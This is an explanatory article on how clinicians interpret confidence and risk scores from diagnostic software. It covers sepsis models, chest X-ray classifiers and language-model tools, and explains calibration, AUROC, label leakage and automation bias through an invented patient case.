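# How clinicians work with diagnostic software that reports its confidence

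## Diagnostic software that reports its confidence

Some clinical software takes in a patient's data, proposes a diagnosis and gives a confidence score, which shows how likely the proposal is to be right. The score can be a percentage, a number out of 100 or a grade such as "high". A confidence score for one condition or event is called a risk score. For example, many US hospitals keep a running estimate of each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs start to fail. All of this software is a form of clinical decision support (CDS), which gives a health professional information or recommendations about a particular patient, but the clinician still makes the diagnosis.

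This software has spread unevenly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) counted 1,430 entries up to the end of 2025, including 331 from that year. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the entries from 2023 to 2025. The list shows which devices companies may sell, but Lee and Youn point out that doctors do not necessarily use them. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 17% of physicians reported using AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% counts any awareness or use of AI at work, and most of that use is documentation and summarising.

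### Three kinds of system

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each finding it covers. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program for chest X-rays, covers ten findings, including consolidation (lung air spaces filled with fluid or pus) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). According to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, its developers trained it on 262,445 X-rays of adults, and it scores each finding from 0 to 100. The readers in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* saw a second copy of the X-ray on which the program had marked the suspicious areas, named the abnormality and given its likelihood as a percentage.

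Record-based models calculate a running risk score from vital signs, blood results and whatever else staff have entered in the electronic health record. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the records company Epic Systems, gives each patient a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, with an alert when the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital. Epic reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Some alerts summon help without waiting for a clinician to read them. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises an evaluation of one that called the hospital's rapid response team automatically. Inpatient deaths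 were lower with the alert in place, but this association can't show that the alert was the cause.

Language-model tools take text, and sometimes images, and return a ranked list of diagnoses with a stated confidence for each. There is no standard format for the confidence score. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to give every diagnosis on their provisional and final lists a number between 0 and 1, while *Just how sure are you?* (2026) uses a scale of 1 to 10. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a model answers a separate question after the work-up about whether the proposed diagnosis is the main reason for the admission, and the probability of that answer serves as the confidence score. These tools are the newest of the three kinds, and their regulatory position is the least settled.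 As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that runs on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

### One patient, from data to decision

Ruth, an invented patient, is 71 and arrives at an emergency department at nine in the evening with a temperature of 38.9 °C and trouble breathing. She has pneumonia and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in an artery of the lung), but nobody knows about either yet. The hospital runs all three kinds of software.

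The sepsis model can start scoring a patient as soon as a nurse enters vital signs, before any blood results exist. These early scores are unreliable. On the developer's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded first-hour scores for patients who had no blood count yet, because those scores had varied so much in the developer's tests. The exclusion removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases, depending on the health system. On a screen, a score based on only a pulse and a temperature can look identical to one based on a full set of results.

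The next test is a chest X-ray, for which the classifier returns 82 for consolidation and low scores for everything else. Consolidation is a finding from which the doctor infers pneumonia, but blood or fluid from a failing heart can fill the air spaces too. A low score would have been even easier to misread. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* cites a comparison of chest X-rays with CT scans of the same patients, in which the X-rays showed only 43.5% of the lung opacities. If Ruth's pneumonia had not shown on the X-ray, a consolidation score of 5 would have been correct for the image even though her lungs were consolidated. Pulmonary embolism is also not one of Lunit's ten findings, so a program like it cannot report Ruth's clot at any level of confidence.

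A higher sepsis score means a higher risk, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30% probability of sepsis, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) note in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The same score can also mean different things in different health systems, so a doctor who moves between them should not assume that a 30 means what it did before. Wong and colleagues calculated the cut-off that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in four US health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients.

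The doctor then types a summary into a language-model tool, which gives pneumonia 0.85, heart failure 0.35, and a flare of chronic lung disease 0.20. These add up to 1.4, which is fine if each number is a separate estimate, because a patient can have two illnesses at once, but the doctor would be wrong to read them as shares of a whole. The bigger problem is that the summary left out Ruth's swollen calf, the one clue that pointed to a clot, so the 0.85 doesn't take it into account.

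The doctor now has three outputs that fit a lung infection, but they are partly based on the same information. The sepsis model and the typed summary both use the same temperature, and the summary may well mention the X-ray result, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. She starts antibiotics, which is right. Whether she also orders the scan that would find the clot depends on whether she is still looking for something else, and nothing on her screens gives her a reason to. She can't decide what to do from the scores alone, because the decision also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

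### What the measures mean

One of the primary-care doctors in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* wanted to know a tool's sensitivity, its specificity and the gold standard behind them before she would trust it. The gold standard comes first because the other two are measured against it. It is the verdict that researchers treat as the truth when they grade a system, and it can be less certain than the name suggests. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection when clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics within a set time of each other, so their standard for sepsis depended partly on what doctors already suspected.

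Their Michigan results make a convenient worked example. Sepsis occurred in 4.1% of the hospital encounters they analysed there, and at a cut-off of 14 the model had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83%. For 1,000 patients, rounded, that gives:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, here 41 in 1,000. Sensitivity is the share of those 41 whom the system flags (25, or about 60%), and specificity is the share of the other 959 whom it correctly leaves unflagged (796, or 83%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (25 of 188, or 13%). This last figure is the one that matters to a doctor responding to an alert, and it depends heavily on prevalence. If half of the 1,000 patients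 had sepsis, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the system would flag 300 patients correctly and 85 wrongly, for a positive predictive value of 78%.

Low prevalence also makes a system look accurate on the patients it does not flag. In October 2026 TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* covered a study of Epic's separate model for children. Across 166,943 emergency visits, the model caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases, with a positive predictive value of 3%. Only about one child in 880 had sepsis, so if a program had never raised an alert, 99.9% of the children it left unflagged would have been free of sepsis. The model's figure was 99%, which the article counts in its favour.

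Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients with the condition above patients without it. Researchers usually measure it by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Michigan's AUROC of 0.82 means that if you picked at random one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the first would have the higher score about 82 times in 100. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order. Calibration is how closely the scores match the actual frequency of the condition. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the cases scored 80% have the condition.

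An AUROC also depends on what the researchers count. Tuttle and colleagues tested the Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they used only the highest score from each stay, the AUROC was 0.86. When they instead checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly score, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. They used the general version of the model, and tuning it to local patients might well have helped. Still, the hour-by-hour figures are closer to what a clinician on the ward experiences.

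### Three things called confidence

People in this field use the word "confidence" for at least three different things, which causes much confusion. One is the model's probability for a particular patient, such as a 70% chance that the patient has pneumonia.

There is also the statistical uncertainty around the 70%. If the developers had trained the model on a different sample of patients, it might have given her anything from 65% to 75%. If the sample had contained few people like Ruth, the range might run from 35% to 90%. A tool that displays only "70%" hides the difference. (The 95% confidence intervals in research papers are something else again. Michigan's AUROC had an interval of 0.81 to 0.83, which shows how precisely the study measured average performance and nothing about how firm any one patient's score is.)

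Diagnostic software can make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians felt significantly more confident with the software's help, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. A study of 16 people could easily miss a real gain in accuracy, so this is weak evidence that there was none. The effect on confidence can also depend on what the software reports. In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, 54 of the 56 users of a fracture-detection tool felt more confident when it flagged a fracture, but only 32 felt more confident about ruling one out when it flagged nothing.

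### Knowing when to follow the system

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. It can mean following wrong advice or missing something the system did not flag, as Ruth's doctor would if she stopped at pneumonia. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence did not track whether the software was right. The paper also describes them as significantly more confident with the software switched on, but the p-value is .058, just above the usual cut-off of .05.

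The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases. A clinician who accepts every answer relies on it appropriately in 80 cases and repeats all 20 of its errors. A colleague who accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones relies on it appropriately in 91 cases, even though she trusts it less.

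A fall in overrides (decisions to reject the system's recommendation) is hard to interpret because the override rate measures only how often clinicians disagree with the system. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that clinicians overrode only 1.7% of predictions scored between 90% and 99%, and treats this as a success for calibrated scores. If a perfectly calibrated system scored 1,000 predictions at 95%, 50 would be wrong. At a 1.7% override rate, clinicians would reject 17 predictions, so even if all 17 were wrong, they would still accept 33 errors.

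The central question is whether seeing the score helps a clinician tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. It can help only if the scores differ between the two, a property that *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls metacognitive sensitivity. Suppose two systems are each right 80 times in 100. One reports 80% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which 20 answers to doubt. The other mostly reports 95% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, so a clinician could use its scores to decide which answers to double-check.

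It is much less clear whether clinicians use it that way. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found conflicting results on whether explanations and confidence displays reliably lead to appropriate use. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can raise trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Part of the problem is what researchers have measured. Only 57 of the 140 studies in the first review measured trust. Of those, 41 used clinicians' own ratings, 17 observed what clinicians did, and just 6 used calibration metrics such as the rate of appropriate trust.

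## How patient data become a confidence score

Diagnostic software collects data from a patient's record, lines them up in time, fills in missing values, computes a raw output and converts that output into a confidence score. The developer or the hospital has to make choices at each step, and a clinician who reads a score of 82 cannot see those choices. Image classifiers follow a shorter version of this process, while language models get their confidence scores in other ways.

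### Collecting the data and lining them up

Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model takes in a patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medications, procedures and past use of care. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system with nine hospitals, set it up. Epic supplied the design and the list of inputs. The health system then had to match each input to its own records and train the model on about 250,000 past visits.

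An error in matching the model's inputs to fields in the hospital's records can be hard to notice. If a hospital linked "respiratory rate" to a field that only the intensive care unit fills in, the model would still score every patient on the other wards without their respiratory rates, and the scores would look normal.

Images lose information at this stage too. In *PolypSAM-Open*, Hasan, Shahriar and colleagues (2026) shrank colonoscopy images of up to 1280 by 1024 pixels to 256 by 256 before their program analysed them. That leaves one pixel for every 20 in the largest originals, so very fine detail can't affect the result.

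Timing is a problem mainly for record-based models. A model that runs every 15 minutes needs a value for each input every 15 minutes, but nobody measures a patient's kidney function that often. A common solution is to carry the last value forward. Suppose the sepsis model scores Ruth at 2:00 a.m. Her pulse reading might be ten minutes old, her blood count four hours old and her kidney result from a clinic visit in the spring, but the score is still timestamped 2:00. Developers can set an expiry time for old values, or give the model the age of each value as an extra input, but a clinician can't tell from the score whether they did.

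Delays in data entry cause a related problem. If a nurse takes Ruth's blood pressure at 1:00 and types it in at 1:40, the model calculates the 1:15 and 1:30 scores without it. If a researcher later tests the model on old records using the time of measurement instead of the time of entry, the model receives information it would not have had that night, and the results look better than they should.

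### Filling in what is missing

No patient has had every test, so the software needs a rule for handling missing results. It can fill in a normal or average value, or estimate the missing value from the others. Some models can work without filling it in.

Dutta and colleagues used a mixture of methods to handle missing data. Where the record had no entry for oxygen, they assumed the patient was breathing room air. This is usually sensible, because staff have little reason to record that a patient is not on oxygen. But if a nurse has put an oxygen mask on a patient and not yet charted it, the calculation treats that patient as someone who doesn't need oxygen.

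They left the other gaps empty because version 2 can handle them. It consists of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the lactate above 2?" (Lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis.) Models of this type usually learn during training which branch to follow when a value is missing. Version 2 therefore handles a patient without a lactate result in roughly the way that suited past patients without one. Most of those patients probably weren't tested because their doctors saw no reason to, and most were probably fine. So the model can treat a missing test as a reassuring sign even though nobody designed it to.

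### Turning the inputs into a probability

Logistic regression is the simplest way to get from inputs to a probability, and version 1 of the Epic model used a form of it. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, together with a starting value, to get a raw output, z. The logistic function then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A z of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a z of 2 gives 88% and a z of −2 gives 12%. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit what happened to past patients.

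An invented sepsis model with three inputs shows what a gap can do:

z = −4 + 0.5 × (degrees above 37 °C) + 1 (if breathing is fast) + 2 (if lactate is high)

Ruth's temperature is 38.9 °C and she is breathing fast, so z is −4 + 0.95 + 1, or −2.05, which gives a probability of 11%. Nobody has measured her lactate yet, so the software assumes it is normal, which adds nothing to z. If her lactate is high, z should be −0.05 and the probability 49%. The screen would also show 11% for a patient with the same signs and a measured normal lactate, so clinicians couldn't tell the two cases apart from the screen unless it listed the missing inputs.

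Tree-based models such as version 2 use their trees' combined output instead of the weighted sum, and usually apply the same logistic function to it. Even so, the Epic score can't be read as a probability of sepsis, because the positive predictive value never went above 50%, however high Dutta and colleagues set the threshold.

Logistic outputs suit a question with a yes-or-no answer. When a model has to choose one diagnosis from a list, developers generally use the softmax function, which turns a set of raw outputs into shares of 100%:

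pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

The software raises e to the power of each raw output and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a model chooses between three diagnoses for Ruth. The last column of this table shows the values from applying the logistic function to the same raw outputs instead.

| Diagnosis | Raw output z | e^z | Softmax | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
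| Pneumonia | 3.0 | 20.1 | 77% | 95% |
| Heart failure | 1.5 | 4.5 | 17% | 82% |
| Flare of chronic lung disease | 0.5 | 1.6 | 6% | 62% |
| Total | | 26.2 | 100% | |

In practice, a developer trains a model with one function or the other, and the raw outputs would differ. The 77% is pneumonia's share among three candidates, assuming exactly one is right, while the 95% is a separate estimate, like those from Ruth's language-model tool.

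The softmax assumption is false for Ruth, because she has both pneumonia and a pulmonary embolism, and the embolism isn't on the list. If the developer had included embolism and its raw output were 2.5, pneumonia would drop from 77% to 52% and embolism would get 32%, with no change in Ruth's condition.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw outputs. Subtracting 3 from each gives 0, −1.5 and −2.5, but the shares are still 77%, 17% and 6%. A patient who strongly resembles past pneumonia cases can therefore get the same 77% as a patient who doesn't much resemble anything on the list. The shares depend on the gaps between the outputs. Doubling all three outputs would double the gaps and raise pneumonia to 95% without changing the ranking, so developers can recalibrate a model by rescaling its raw outputs.

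### When the score repeats the doctor's suspicion

Suppose the invented sepsis model also added 2 to z if the patient was on antibiotics. When Ruth's doctor starts antibiotics, her score jumps from 11% to 49%, though her condition hasn't changed. A colleague who checks the screen afterwards may well take the higher score as independent support for the doctor's decision, when it mostly reflects that decision.

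Researchers call it label leakage when the inputs contain information about the answer that wouldn't be available when a prediction would be useful. Antibiotics are the obvious example, but an order for a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) can have the same effect, because doctors order one when they suspect a serious infection.

The best-known test of this concerned version 1 of the Epic model, whose inputs included antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) reviewed 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They calculated the AUROC using the highest score from each stay, then repeated the calculation using only the scores from before a particular event, such as an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate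 test. They took these orders as signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids) | 0.55 |
| Before an order for blood cultures | 0.53 |
| Before the first test order (cultures or lactate) | 0.49 |
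| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 |

An AUROC of 0.87 would be good, and 0.47 is no better than chance. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught 79% of sepsis cases when every score counted, but only 20% before the first of the four orders. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of those orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. So a study that counts scores only until the patient meets the criteria, as many do, can still count cases that doctors had already spotted as successes for the model.

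Leakage is probably not the only cause of the drop, because the model also has less data early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On those figures, having to predict earlier could account for 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, or more than half. The method may also have lowered the result, because the highest of a few early scores will tend to be lower than the highest score from a whole stay.

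Still, an early-warning score that only works late is of little use to clinicians, whatever the reason. Other tests of version 1 also suggested that it worked late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, where the median warning time was zero minutes. Results varied widely between hospitals, and Tuttle and colleagues cite AUROCs for version 1 from 0.47 to 0.83.

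Version 1 has been partly replaced, though more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. Version 2 performs much better. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, its AUROCs at the four health systems they studied fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Michigan's was 0.80, compared with the 0.47 that Kamran and colleagues had found there for version 1, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. In the cases it caught, version 2 flagged sepsis a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the health system.

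One weakness of that study is that clinicians could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by running version 2 silently on 198,494 visits. They concluded that the model did not get significantly worse when they looked only at scores from before treatment, but their results are less reassuring. Their main definition of sepsis sets its start at the first culture or antibiotic, so excluding scores that came after a culture or antibiotic order removes very little and could hardly lower the AUROC. The lactate order is a better test because it isn't used to set the start time, and before the first lactate order the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. (A different measure, which depends on how many flagged patients really have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, perhaps because sepsis was more common among the patients left in that analysis.) An AUROC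 of 0.75 is far better than chance, but the drop suggests that the model still gets some of its accuracy from what doctors do.

Some of the doctor's influence is in the answers the model learns from, so better inputs can't remove all of it. Version 2 trains on a definition of sepsis that relies on doctors' orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the definition leaves out anyone with sepsis who never received cultures and antibiotics. A model trained this way learns from a missed case as if the patient did not have sepsis.

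Orders can still be useful inputs, because a doctor's suspicion is good evidence. A score that includes orders could help someone who isn't at the bedside, such as a nurse in charge of several wards, but it is a poor second opinion for the doctor who placed them.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A model can also report high confidence for data unlike anything in its training data. If someone enters Ruth's temperature into the invented sepsis model in Fahrenheit, as 102, the formula treats it as 65 degrees above normal, z comes to 29.5 and the probability rounds to 100%. Real software would normally reject such a temperature, but the formula itself doesn't check whether a value is plausible, and more extreme values push its output closer to certainty.

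A check like that is harder to write for images. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, and some software outlines the polyps on the screen. The camera also picks up surgical instruments such as forceps and wire snares. Hasan and colleagues further trained MedSAM, a general program for outlining structures in medical images, on pictures of polyps. They measured how well it could separate images of polyps from 590 images of instruments, which were not in its training data. The AUROC was 0.4263, slightly worse than chance (0.5), and the program often outlined the instruments as if they were polyps.

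PolypSAM-Open addresses this problem by adding a component that turns each image into a list of 64 numbers. During training, the researchers replaced 15% of the polyp images with random noise. Training pulled the lists for polyp images close together and pushed the lists for noise away. For a new image, the software measures how far its list is from the centre of the polyp cluster, and a long distance means the image is unfamiliar. With this measure, the AUROC rose to 0.9535, although training had included no instruments.

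They also tried using the improved program's ordinary confidence, its highest softmax probability, to pick out the instruments. That gave an AUROC of 0.5074, about as good as guessing. They think this happened because instruments have sharp edges, which the program can outline with high confidence. On this account, the score reflected how certain the program was about where an object's edge ran, not whether the object was a polyp.

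The distance check makes mistakes too. When the researchers set it to accept 95% of polyp images, it caught 79% of the instruments. No doctors took part in the experiment, and the researchers supplied a box around each object to show the program where to look. Metal instruments also look very different from polyps. A rare type of growth, or a scan from a kind of patient missing from the training data, could be much harder to pick out.

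### How language models produce confidence

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a raw output for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities. *Just how sure are you?* sorts most ways of getting a confidence score from such a model into three families: asking the model to state it, reading it from the token probabilities, and checking whether repeated answers agree.

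The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. The user adds a line such as "rate your confidence from 0 to 100", which works with any model. But the score is generated text, like the rest of the reply. A model can write "90" because a number like that usually follows an answer, without calculating how often such answers are wrong.

A model calculates token probabilities as it generates an answer. If it answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the developer can look up the probability it gave to the token "B". Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared these probabilities with the confidence the models stated. They tested nine models available in 2024 on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam, asking for a letter and a confidence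 from 0 to 100 each time.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Every model typically gave a confidence of 90 or more, usually in multiples of five, whether its answer was right or wrong. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o, the most accurate. The AUROC of token probability ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 and was higher than that of stated confidence in all nine models.

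For GPT-4o, the researchers picked the cut-off on each measure that best separated right answers from wrong ones. With token probability, 98% of answers above the cut-off were right, compared with 66% below it. With stated confidence, the figures were 95% and 79%. However, the best cut-off for token probability was so high that it rounds to 100%. A doctor would naturally read a token probability of 97% as near certainty, but it falls below the cut-off, in the group of answers that were wrong about a third of the time.

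There are other reasons for caution about token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues left out the Claude and Gemini models because their makers did not give users access to the probabilities at the time. On exam questions from mainland China, the AUROC for two of the smaller models fell to 0.56 and 0.59. A real diagnosis can also be worded in several ways, unlike a single-letter exam answer. A model might write "pneumonia", "chest infection" or "infection of the right lower lobe" for the same illness, and each wording takes part of the probability. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) object in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that the probability of the next word is not a pre-test probability, which is a doctor's estimate of how likely a disease is before a test.

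Measuring how often repeated answers agree avoids the wording problem, provided that someone groups the answers by meaning. If Ruth's doctor ran the same summary ten times and got pneumonia eight times, the confidence would be 80%. This takes ten times as much computing, and it measures how consistent the model is rather than whether it is right. Ruth's summary left out her swollen calf, so all ten runs would lack that clue and might agree on the same incomplete answer.

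*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) used this method on clinical problems that were difficult for the models. Even the best performers, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, reported more confidence than their accuracy justified, though larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones. Bentegeac and colleagues also found that both of their measures worked better in more accurate models. The newest models may therefore do better than these results suggest, but that is an extrapolation.

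Recognising that a case is uncertain seems to be a separate skill from diagnosing it, and one that models mostly lack without special training. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) tested models on hospital records. Without further training, the best scored 0.057 out of 1 for accuracy in recognising diagnostic uncertainty. Models trained for this task scored between 0.594 and 0.658.

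Training can improve stated confidence as well. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) studied two small models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, using multiple-choice questions about medical images. Before any extra training, MedGemma was right 24% of the time on the hardest of three question sets, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 66 percentage points. This implies that its stated confidence averaged about 90%. Qwen was right 20% of the time with a gap of 79 points, so its stated confidence must have averaged close to 100%.

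A model can sometimes guess the answer from the wording of the options alone, so the researchers tried to tie its confidence to what the image shows. They showed each model the training questions in four versions, pairing either the real image or a black square with either the original answer options or a shuffled set with new wrong answers. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of correct answers became the target for its stated confidence. If it got a question right nine times with the image and three times with the black square, its stated confidence was supposed to fall from 90% to 30%.

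Averaged over the three question sets, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 42 points to 16 for MedGemma and from 56 to 17 for Qwen. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.55 to 0.69 for MedGemma and from 0.53 to 0.69 for Qwen. Most of MedGemma's improvement in AUROC came from the easiest set, which was also the source of its training questions. Its AUROC on that set rose from 0.63 to 0.93. On the hardest set, which required several steps of clinical reasoning, the trained models scored 0.51 and 0.49, so their stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, although it was lower and closer to their real accuracy.

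## Whether the score means what it says

A risk score means what it says if it is well calibrated. The formal condition is:

P(patient has the condition | score = p) = p, for every value of p

The vertical bar means "given that". For a system that names one diagnosis and reports its confidence in that diagnosis, "patient has the condition" becomes "diagnosis is correct". No real system meets this requirement exactly, so researchers try to measure how far off the scores are.

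### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Suppose 20 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and a model gives those 20 a score of 40% and the other 80 a score of 30%. It ranks the patients perfectly, so its AUROC is 1, but its probabilities are badly wrong, because the actual rates of pneumonia in the two groups are 100% and 0%. A doctor who treated only patients who scored above 50% would treat no one. The system described earlier that reported 80% for every answer has the opposite problem, because it is perfectly calibrated but can't rank its answers.

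Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to show that a model can rank patients well even when its probabilities are wrong. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then score too low for the more extensive cancer surgery.

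Poor calibration can outweigh a slight advantage in ranking patients by risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models that predict ten-year cardiovascular risk, using data from 2 million UK patients. The NICE Framingham model had an AUROC of 0.776 and QRISK2 had 0.771, but Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and QRISK2 would select 110.

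### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram is the usual way to look at calibration. Researchers group cases by score, then plot each group's average score on the horizontal axis against the share of cases diagnosed correctly on the vertical axis. The points lie close to the diagonal if the system is well calibrated and below it if the system is overconfident.

If a system scores 100 cases at 90% and gets 78 of them right, its point is at 78%, which is 12 percentage points below the diagonal. The table adds two more invented groups.

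| Score | Cases | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 78 | 78% | 12 points |
| 70% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 5 points |
| 50% | 200 | 96 | 48% | 2 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |share correct − average score|

The average gap, weighted by group size, is (100 × 12 + 200 × 5 + 200 × 2) ÷ 500, or 5.2 points. But the gap is 12 points in the group where a doctor is most likely to trust the system, so some researchers also report the largest gap, called the maximum calibration error.

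The ECE also ignores the direction of each gap, so it can't show whether the scores are too high or too low. Its value depends on how the researchers group the scores. If a wide group contains some scores that are too high and others that are too low, the errors can cancel out. The integrated calibration index (ICI) avoids grouping by fitting a smooth curve and averaging its distance from the diagonal.

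Both measures tend to make a good system look worse than it is. A perfectly calibrated system that scored 100 cases at 90% would get exactly 90 right only about 13% of the time. The rest of the time, chance alone would produce a gap, and because the formula ignores direction, gaps above and below 90% add up instead of cancelling out. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) points out that the estimated ICI is always above zero, even for a fully calibrated model.

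The problem is worst in small tests. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney disease models on 97 patients from a public demonstration dataset, and the confidence interval around the expected calibration error (ECE) was up to 18 points wide for some models. In the invented example, the 12-point gap is unlikely to be luck, because the 95% confidence interval for 78 out of 100 runs from about 69% to 85%.

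The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the score p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the patient has the condition (or the diagnosis was right) and 0 otherwise:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If a system gives 100 diagnoses a confidence of 90% each and 78 are right, each right answer scores 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.186. If the system had given them all 78%, the average would have been 0.172. The difference of 0.0144 is the 12-point gap squared (0.12²), and it is the part due to miscalibration. The rest comes from the system's failure to separate the 78 right answers from the 22 wrong ones.

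A Brier score also depends on how common the condition is. A model that gave every patient a probability equal to the prevalence would score 0.25 if half of them had the condition, but about 0.01 if 1% did. A model that scores 0.02 can therefore be worse than one that only uses the prevalence. Researchers often rescale the score as 1 − (Brier ÷ Brier of the prevalence-only model), so that 0 means the model is no better than using the prevalence and 1 means its predictions are perfect.

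*Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Recalibrating the model lowered its Brier score from 0.218 to 0.185 and left it with an ECE of only 1.4 points. Despite this good calibration, the Brier score was still far from zero because the model's AUROC was about 0.82, which leaves many patients with mid-range probabilities.

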